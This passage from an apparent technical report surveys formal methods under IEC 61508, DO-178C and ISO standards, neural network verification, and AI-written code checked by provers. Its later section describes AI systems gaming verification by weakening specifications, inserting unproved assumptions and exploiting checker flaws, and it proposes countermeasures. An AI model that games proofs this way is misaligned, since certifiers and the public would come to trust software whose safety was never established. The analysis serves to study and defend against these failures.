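| Design | 5 | Proving that the design fulfils the requirements; model checking the design |
| From design to code | 3 | Generating source code automatically |
| Source code | 4 | Proving that certain run-time errors cannot occur |
| Test generation | 5 | Deriving tests from the formal requirements or design |
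| Other checks | 3 | Coding rules, worst-case running time, run-time monitoring |

An assessor could ask whether the developer had done each task. Ladkin also wanted one entry for formal methods, highly recommended at every SIL, to replace the separate entries for formal and semi-formal methods. The safety case would have to name the techniques and tools and state what each had established. In his imaginary example, the developers write the safety requirements in Z and the design in TLA+, a notation for systems that change over time. They translate the Z by hand, prove that the design fulfils the translated requirements, and check the proof with a tool, which exposes three errors. An assessor who reads this can see what the proof covers and that the hand translation needs checking.

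#### Proposals A to E

Ladkin did not think a better list of methods was enough. His five main proposals concern properties of the software itself, and Ladkin (2011) explains them at more length in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*. In them, "executable source code level" means the version of the program that the developer chooses to treat as source code. The developer has to choose because there may be several versions, for example when one tool turns a state diagram into C and another compiles the C.

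| Proposal | What the developer would have to show | Mistakes it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| A | The requirements are exact, consistent and relatively complete | Contradictions and some missing requirements |
| B | The design fulfils the requirements | Design errors |
| C | The source code fulfils the design | Coding errors |
| D | The compiled program fulfils the source code | Compiler errors |
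| E | Run-time errors do not contribute to dangerous failures | Harm from errors such as overflow or division by zero |

"Relatively complete" means that the requirements rule out every dangerous behaviour that their own notation can express. Ladkin gives the example of a requirement that nobody should shut the stable door after the horse has bolted. The notation already includes words for the door and the horse, so the developers must also decide whether to shut the door beforehand. They cannot be expected to consider whether the oil on the hinges gives off poisonous fumes, because the notation includes no words for oil or fumes.

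A specification of MCAS that mentioned only "the angle" could have passed this test, because nobody could have used it to express a difference between the real angle and a false reading. If it had named the real angle and both readings separately, the test would have forced the engineers to decide what MCAS should do when they disagreed.

The proposals allow for testing, though Ladkin could not specify its role. He considered routine testing essential even for the most dependable systems, but found no agreement on what it establishes.

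He also suggested resetting the software SILs to levels that testing could demonstrate. The target for SIL 3 would be about one failure in 100,000 hours, which is now the loosest limit for SIL 1. Demonstrating it would take 52 years of failure-free operation, as calculated above, or six months with about 100 copies running at once. Anything stricter would require that test plus evidence from Proposals A to E.

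### The 2024 technical specification

The IEC published much of this scheme in August 2024 as the technical specification IEC TS 61508-3-2 (IEC 2024). It gives requirements and guidance for using "mathematical and logical techniques", its more precise name for formal methods. Its introduction agrees with part of the critics' case, stating that the methods recommended in the 2010 tables do not rule out run-time failures.

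Five of the specification's clauses cover the subjects of Proposals A to E in the same order: a formal specification of the safety requirements, a formal design, the choice of executable source code level, compilation, and run-time errors. A binding annex then lists the applicable techniques. The specification keeps Ladkin's term for the source code level, but it is narrower than Proposal A because it starts from the safety requirements alone.

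Under these definitions, a formal language may consist of diagrams if a computer can decide whether a diagram is valid. A formal specification must also have an exact meaning. A team could therefore present a state diagram with an exact meaning as formal, whereas the 2010 tables list state machines under semi-formal methods.

#### An assurance point, worked through

The central idea is the assurance point, which consists of two artefacts and a provable property of the pair. The artefacts may be programs or documents. One kind pairs a specification with source code, and the property is that the code fulfils the specification. The IEC defines "fulfil" to mean that the specification follows, in a formal logic, from the exact meaning of the code.

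The corrected tank valve can serve as an example. The specification describes what must happen each time the program runs:

1. If the pressure is high, the valve is closed.
2. If the pressure is normal and the operator presses reset, the valve is open.
3. If the pressure is normal and nobody presses reset, the valve stays as it was.

The program has three yes-or-no variables, called "high", "reset" and "closed", and one line of code:

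- closed = high or (closed and not reset)

The proof takes one step for each requirement. If "high" is true, the expression is true whatever the other values, so the valve is closed. If "high" is false and "reset" is true, both halves of the expression are false, so the valve is open. If both are false, the expression reduces to the old value of "closed", so the valve does not move. The code therefore meets the specification for every combination of inputs.

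Suppose the programmer had put the brackets in a different place:

- closed = (high or closed) and not reset

| Pressure | Reset | Required | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Not pressed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| High | Pressed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Normal | Pressed | Open | Open | Open |
| Normal | Not pressed | As before | As before | As before |

The second program opens the valve if the operator presses reset while the pressure is high. The proof of the first requirement fails, and a tool can report that combination as the reason.

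The assurance point covers only these two artefacts. The developer needs another assurance point to show that the compiled program behaves like the source code. If the computer restarts after a power cut, the program may begin with "closed" set to false. If the pressure has returned to normal, the valve then opens although nobody pressed reset. The proof still holds because the three requirements do not mention restarts. The IEC lists this kind of gap, a specification that fails to exclude some dangerous behaviour, as one of three ways in which safety requirements can be inadequate. The other two are ambiguity and a notation too crude to separate dangerous from harmless behaviour, so that the specification forbids both.

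#### What a developer has to do

Calling something an assurance point means that a proof is possible in principle. The IEC notes that the full proof may be too complex to write out or for an assessor to check reliably. A developer has to satisfy only the clauses for the stages where it claims to use the techniques, and it has to justify the selection. A company could therefore choose to prove only that its source code is free of run-time errors and present that as a limited, exact claim.

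This flexibility makes the specification easier to adopt but weakens it as a replacement for the lists. Ladkin wanted developers to demonstrate the whole chain from requirements to compiled code, whereas the IEC describes the chain and lets them choose which links to demonstrate. The specification still helps assessors, because developers must name the two artefacts and the property, which the old entry for formal methods did not require.

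### The third edition

The revision of IEC 61508 took longer. The IEC circulated a committee draft in October 2022, and Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, predicted that parts of it would make some people "very unhappy". The draft of Part 3 for public voting followed in February 2025, and the IEC registered the final draft in June 2026. The vote on it closed on 13 November 2026, but the catalogue entry for the new Part 3 (IEC, 2026) still lists it as in development and gives no result. Before the final vote, The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecast publication in early 2027. Until the new edition is published, the 2010 edition applies.

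National committees can approve or reject a final draft but can no longer change its substance, so the announced changes will probably stand if the vote succeeded. The IEC has clarified the requirements for formal methods in every phase of software development, and Part 3 now refers to the 2024 specification. Developers and assessors who disagree about whether something counts as a formal method will therefore have definitions to consult. The lists of methods remain, since the IEC's 2025 draft kept the binding annex for selecting techniques and the advisory annexes of detailed tables and properties.

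The new edition also moves the analysis of how the software could fail from the final safety assessment to the design of the architecture. Engineers who discover during design that a function depends on one sensor can still add another, which is much harder once the product is ready for assessment. The edition separates the SIL that a safety function requires from the systematic capability that the software has achieved. It adds requirements on regression testing, the repetition of tests after a change. It also incorporates an earlier specification on reusing existing software and extends it to the two highest levels of systematic capability.

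#### Rules for tools

A new binding annex, Annex H, covers development support tools such as compilers, code generators and provers. The 2010 edition already divided these into three classes. Tools in the first class, such as text editors, produce nothing that becomes part of the program. A fault in a tool of the second class, such as a test tool, could hide an error, and a fault in a tool of the third, such as a compiler, could introduce one.

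Under the 2025 draft of the annex, developers are to plan how they will use and qualify each tool, classify it according to that use, and obtain adequate documentation for users. Classifying tools by use resembles the tool confidence levels of ISO 26262. If assessors apply Annex H the same way, a prover that replaces tests will again need much stronger evidence than one used alongside them.

#### Security left to other standards

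Ladkin reduced his part in the revision from December 2019 because he disagreed with its treatment of cybersecurity, which he described as "essentially completely left out". The new edition includes some requirements on deliberate attacks in the analysis of hazards and risks, but otherwise refers readers to other standards for protection against them.

The omission also affects the case for formal methods. Ladkin estimates that about 90 per cent of published vulnerabilities in industrial control systems arise because programs do not strictly check the type of data they receive. Languages such as SPARK enforce strict types, and their tools can prove that no input causes an overflow or a read outside an array. The same proof would be evidence of both safety and security, but a developer who wants credit for security will have to claim it under another standard.

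## Neural networks and AI-written code under these standards (2017–2026)

The third edition of IEC 61508 also has to deal with artificial intelligence, which earlier editions mentioned only as a way to correct faults. A safety-critical product may contain a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training instead of written requirements, or ordinary code that an AI system wrote. The existing standards do not fit neural networks, so regulators are writing new rules for them. The standards fit AI-written code much better because they already let a company use an untrusted tool if something trustworthy checks its output.

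### Why the standards do not fit a trained network

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer. Many networks apply a function called ReLU between layers, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A training program, rather than a developer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs match a large set of examples.

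SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides presented to the FAA, contrasts neural networks with conventional software. People design conventional software so that other people can understand it, and they can trace its source code to functional requirements. A machine produces a network's detailed design, which people cannot directly understand or trace to what the aircraft needs.

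DO-178C requires evidence that the code complies with the low-level requirements and that those comply with the high-level requirements. An applicant could try to treat a network's weights as low-level requirements, since a programmer can write code directly from them. A tool could then easily show that the code complies with the weights, but a reviewer could not check the weights against the high-level requirements by reading them one by one. Each of the collision-avoidance networks described below contains about 13,300 trained numbers, and a reviewer can't tell from a single value, such as 0.083, whether the aircraft will turn in time.

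Structural coverage also provides little evidence about a network. The code consists of a few loops that multiply and add, and one decision that replaces negative sums with zero. Some sums in a single run will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so one test can execute every statement and achieve full MC/DC. A network with random weights would achieve the same coverage, because the weights are data and coverage measures only code.

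ISO 26262 has the same two problems, since Part 6 also relies on traceable requirements and structural coverage. A third problem is that it covers harm from malfunctioning electronics, while a network that fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume may be running exactly as its developers built it. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from the limits of a function that has not malfunctioned.

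SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report reviewed the existing standards for software, hardware and systems. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* says the report's aim was to work out what a new standard would need. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* says the report concluded that the existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

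### What network verification proves

Formal methods can still prove some properties of a trained network. Researchers have studied the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, more than any others. The system advises the aircraft to carry on ("clear of conflict") or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Its original design looks up the advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for an avionics computer. Researchers at Stanford University trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and together they take up less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of both, and 300 ReLU units in six layers. It scores each of the five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

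In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a tool that could prove properties of these networks. One such property is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit whenever an intruder is more than 17 kilometres away and far slower than the drone.

#### Splitting the cases

A much smaller network shows how a verifier works. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1. One unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.

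Simple range analysis cannot prove this. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the analysis concludes only that the sum is at most 2. The verifier therefore splits the problem according to the sign of x:

| Case | First unit | Second unit | Output | Largest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is zero or positive | x | 0 | x | 1 |
| x is negative | 0 | −x | −x | 1 |

Within each case the network is a plain linear formula, which standard algebra can handle, and the property holds in both.

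A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for a verifier to try. If range analysis shows that a unit's input is always positive in the region of interest, the verifier does not need to split that unit into cases. Reluplex postponed each split for as long as it could. A verifier can also drop a group of combinations once it has shown that the property holds for all of them.

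#### Solving times

Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove the property for 41 of the 45 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. It also tested 36 networks for a related property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst of the five scores in the same region, and found counter-examples in 35. In those situations the network ranks turning the drone above letting it carry on, although the intruder is slow and far away.

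An annual competition for network verifiers now uses these networks as one of its benchmarks. The benchmark has 186 problems, four properties for each network and six others, and allows 116 seconds for each problem. By 2023 the strongest tools could solve all of them, partly because of faster hardware. Newer tools also divide the range of the five inputs into small boxes and analyse each box separately, which needs far fewer splits. This works well with five inputs but not with a camera image, which may have hundreds of thousands.

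#### What remains unproved

A network could satisfy every proved property and still give bad advice in situations those properties don't cover. ACAS Xu is also a favourable case, because the table defines what the networks should do. Nobody has a formula for what a runway looks like, so for image networks engineers often prove only that small changes to one particular image do not alter the answer, and the proof does not extend to other images.

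A proof about a neural network may also fail to cover the program that runs it. Urban and Miné note that some verification tools are sound only for an idealised program, such as one that calculates with exact numbers where the computer rounds them. A property that holds by a very small margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail on the aircraft. Urban and Miné consider soundness for floating-point arithmetic one of the properties that safety-critical industries want from a tool.

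Industry has tried the technique on other networks. According to 2023 slides by Collins Aerospace, engineers used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to check the properties and robustness of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The results matched expectations, but the slides do not settle how to cover the whole range of inputs.

The same slides describe run-time assurance, in which a conventional program monitors the network and takes over if its output looks dangerous. Engineers can write requirements for the monitor, prove that its code meets them, and trace both in the usual way. They then need less evidence about the network, provided the monitor detects every dangerous output early enough to correct it. Collins Aerospace tried this arrangement with a deliberately defective network.

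### The rules for aviation

EASA began with guidance, publishing a first concept paper on machine learning in December 2021 and a second in March 2024. The 283-page second paper covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. EASA does not treat this guidance as definitive, but can apply it to individual projects through special conditions, and said in its 2023 roadmap that it was already doing so.

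The concept papers rely on what EASA calls learning assurance. Since nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, the applicant has to justify the data and the training. A company that trains a camera network to find runways would first define the conditions in which it will operate, such as daylight landings in certain weather. It would then show that the training images represent those conditions, that the network performs well on images not used in training, and that its output stays stable under small disturbances. NASA (2024) lists similar evidence, including how well the data cover the requirements, along with formal methods for stating and checking properties.

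EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* tested how far formal methods could help with this evidence. The network in the study estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing for maintenance staff on the ground. The project applied formal methods to the network's stability, its robustness and some of its intended behaviour, which for such a network might include never raising the estimate as the signs of wear increase. The engineers also needed statistical techniques, and an estimate for maintenance staff is far less critical than a command to the control surfaces. The study therefore supports using formal methods alongside other evidence for a modest application, but gives no reason to expect a proof that a whole network is correct.

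#### EASA's proposed rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed regulations for AI. EASA describes them as detailed specifications on trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, which a second proposal will adapt to particular areas of aviation.

Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had still not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Applicants therefore still rely on the concept papers. In June, EASA released a proposed third issue, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, in which no person may be present during the operation.

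#### The industry standard

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing the technical standard, which will be numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its central concept is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more networks and the data processing they need. Engineers assure the constituent as a single unit. Conventional standards, including DO-178C for ordinary software, still apply to the rest of the system.

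According to the committee's slides, the first issue covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples before delivery and do not learn in service. Applicants also cannot use it above development assurance level C, which corresponds to software level C in DO-178C. It therefore excludes networks whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, although aircraft makers have most often used proof for functions at those levels. To use a network in such a function, a designer would have to arrange the system so that the network's own failure is less serious, for example by adding an independent monitor.

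The committee planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents with use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning should follow by the end of June 2027. The delay is not surprising, since SAE's first ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments.

### The rules for cars and industrial systems

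The car industry got its document earlier, in December 2024, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A publicly available specification (PAS) needs less agreement among national bodies than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and covers safety risks from inadequate output of an AI component as well as from faults. Like EASA's papers, it deals at length with how developers collect and check data. It also calls for them to assemble the evidence into an argument that the component is safe, much as critics of the older standards had recommended.

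For industrial systems, ISO and the IEC published a technical report in 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which divides AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I.** Developers can apply existing functional safety standards to the technology.
- **Class II.** The existing standards do not fully apply, but developers can identify the properties that the technology needs and find ways to show them.
- **Class III.** Developers cannot yet do either.

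A small program whose rules engineers can read and test might belong in class I. The ACAS Xu networks could plausibly belong in class II, because engineers can state and verify properties of them. The class does not measure how dangerous the application is, so it does not replace the SIL.

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes under the name "software technology class" but contains few requirements on AI. In its catalogue entry for Part 1, the IEC describes the change as a clarification of the scope, with references to guidance elsewhere. The public draft of Part 3 applies to class I, but its scope clause is ambiguous about classes II and III. The draft refers readers to TR 5469 and to the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which develops the report into more detailed specifications. A company that wants to put a neural network in a safety function will therefore find definitions in IEC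 61508 but will have to look elsewhere for most of the method.

### AI-written code and the trusted checker

DO-178C has no rule about who may write source code. A company that uses an AI system to draft a C function must meet the same objectives as if an employee had written it. The tool qualification rules apply only when the company wants to skip some of the checking because the AI produced the code.

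A company could hardly qualify a large language model as a code generator for level A. DO-330's strictest level assumes that the tool maker can trace the tool's code to written requirements. Nobody can do this for a language model, because the part that generates the code is itself a trained network.

The alternative is to trust the proof checker instead of the generator. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI particularly well because when a language model produces convincing nonsense, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that has itself been verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting through. Kleppmann would take AI-written code with a checked proof over handwritten code without one.

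Regulators already accept this logic for other tools. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". The same idea underlies the Munich engineers' use of a second tool to check generated code, and the ISO 26262 rule on tools whose mistakes a company would very probably catch.

Suppose an AI system writes the two-sensor average in SPARK, using a contract that engineers have already written and reviewed. If the AI puts the wrong limit in the range check, GNATprove cannot prove that the sum fits in 16 bits. The AI reads the error message and corrects the code, and it may repeat this many times unsupervised. Only the prover's last run, on the final code and the reviewed contract, counts as evidence.

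### How well AI systems write proofs

Researchers usually test AI systems on existing verified programs. They remove the proofs or annotations, ask the system to restore them, and run the verification tool on the result.

An early benchmark, *DafnyBench* (Loughridge et al.), tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 on more than 750 programs with about 53,000 lines of code. The programs were in Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts. In 2025 Marcos Cramer and Lucian McIntyre ran a similar test on SPARK with GPT-4o. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) used 849 harder proof tasks from eight systems written in Rust and verified with the tool Verus. Newer provers work on Verina, a set of problems in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports Verina scores for the company's own prover and a rival's.

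| Benchmark | Language or tool | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | 68% of programs verified |
| Cramer and McIntyre | SPARK | About half of the cases |
| VeruSAGE | Rust with Verus | More than 80% of tasks |
| Verina | Lean | 100%, against 96.8% for the rival, according to the vendor |

The rows do not compare the languages fairly, because the problems differ in difficulty and the models differ in age. GPT-4o was already an old model in 2025, so current systems can probably do better than the SPARK figure.

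Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a larger project, a proof about the Move programming language's borrow checker, which prevents unsafe use of memory. The work took 27 working days with AI assistance, against an estimated five to six months without it. If the estimate is right, AI made the work four or five times faster.

In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work, done with the formal methods company Theorem, also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the size of the result, which averages nearly 1.5 million lines per library, more than any team of people could write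 or read.

Google DeepMind followed in November. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the Signal messaging app down to machine instructions. It reports more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million. The proof covered a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

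Both projects worked on compiled code, whereas in 2013 Moy and Ledinot had thought functional properties could be proved only in source code. If AI systems can routinely prove such properties of compiled avionics software, an applicant would no longer need separate evidence that the compiler preserved them. But neither project dealt with aircraft or car software, and the Anthropic proofs concerned security properties, which are narrower than a full statement of what each library should do.

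AI could also help most where adoption of formal verification has been weakest, because a system that supplies loop invariants and intermediate proof steps would lower the cost for companies without specialists like Airbus's. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by the verification company Galois, reports that the AI coding agent Claude Code completed many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a human "project manager" to direct the work.

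### Where the argument weakens

#### Wrong and weak specifications

A proof checker can establish only that a proof supports the stated theorem. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easy to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their examples come mostly from academic studies.

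In one example, researchers asked an AI system to translate a deliberately false step into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, meaning a non-negative whole number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean accepts the false statement as proved.

Other studies they cite measured how often such errors occur. One system produced Lean statements that compiled in 89.5 per cent of cases but expressed the intended meaning in only 60.5 per cent. In another study, AI-written specifications for Verus left out assumptions, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. AI systems used to judge the specifications missed a quarter of these failures.

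The method used in SPARK and Frama-C catches some of these mistakes. If an AI gives a function an impossible precondition, the function's own proof succeeds, but the proof of any code that calls it fails because the precondition cannot be met. This check is missing at the top of the program, where an unproved scheduler makes the call. The method also does not catch a postcondition that is too weak. For example, a tank valve program that always keeps the valve closed satisfies the requirement that the valve be closed when pressure is high.

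A programmer who understood the plant would not write that program, but an AI system told to make the proof succeed might, because the easiest way to succeed may be to weaken the statement being proved. The obvious precaution is for people to write or approve the contracts and for the project's tools to stop the AI from changing them. DO-333 already requires a review of each translation from ordinary language into logic, and this review becomes more important when an AI does the translating.

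A similar risk arises when an AI models a program instead of proving the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus mention a test in which Claude had to model the protocol that etcd, a widely used database, uses to keep its copies consistent. Claude's model passed every check, but it essentially reproduced the description in the original research paper and had little to do with etcd's code. Such a proof would not satisfy DO-333, which requires the applicant to show that a model represents the software conservatively.

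#### Trust in the checker

Kleppmann's argument is strongest for proof assistants such as Lean. Urban and Miné also note that these tools have a small trusted core, which reduces the chance of error. The tools that aircraft and car makers use, such as GNATprove and Frama-C, depend instead on large programs that could contain mistakes, like the one Ford's researchers found in BTC's verification tool.

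A mistake of this kind has rarely mattered, because an engineer is unlikely to write a wrong program that the tool would accept. An AI that tries thousands of versions until one passes is more likely to find such a program. DO-330 sets a prover's qualification level regardless of how the code was produced. At level A, a prover that replaces tests may need only TQL-4, and an authority could reasonably want more evidence when an AI writes the code.

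AI systems can also bypass a sound checker. SPARK and Lean both let users add assumptions that the tool accepts without proof, and an AI that cannot complete a proof may insert such an assumption. A script can easily search for these assumptions. Pothon's conditions for leaving a generator unqualified apply here too. The AI should have no access to the prover's settings, and the same AI should not be the only author of both the code and the contract.

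#### Objectives that proof does not touch

Even with a perfect proof, DO-178C still requires engineers to test the program on its target computer, determine its running time and stack use, test it against high-level requirements that are not formal, and decide whether each derived requirement should exist. Scania's second study shows why that last judgement is hard to automate. Six proofs failed because the code and the requirements disagreed, and the team had to talk to the engineers to learn that the requirements were wrong.

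Extraneous code could become a larger problem, because finding it depends mostly on reviewers. An AI can write code much faster than anyone can review it, and it may add seemingly useful functions that no requirement calls for. The cost of this review depends on the amount of code, so a company that saves money on writing and proving code could spend some of the savings on review.

DO-178C also does not settle whether a second AI system, perhaps with the same training, counts as someone other than the author, as independence requires. An applicant would have to agree on this with its certification authority in the certification plan.

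### Commercial tools

AdaCore has begun to sell this combination as GNAT Foundry, which pairs AI-written code with SPARK proofs. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* introduced the product on 26 November 2026, under the title "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code". AdaCore claims that it "proves every line", which could mean either that SPARK proves each line causes no run-time error or that it proves each function meets a full contract. A buyer would need to know who writes the contracts and how much they specify.

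Earlier that month AdaCore announced that it would work with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on Verus, the tool in the VeruSAGE benchmark. Rust's compiler already rules out many memory errors, and Verus adds proofs that the code does what its contract requires. In the press release, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* (Barker, 2026), AdaCore's Quentin Ochem says that AI increases the need for verification and makes it easier by helping developers write specifications and annotations.

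The announcement describes plans and gives no results. To claim certification credit for a Verus proof, a company would need evidence that Verus is sound and a qualification package for it. AdaCore already supplies qualification material for its SPARK tools, so doing the same for Verus may be its most useful contribution to the partnership.
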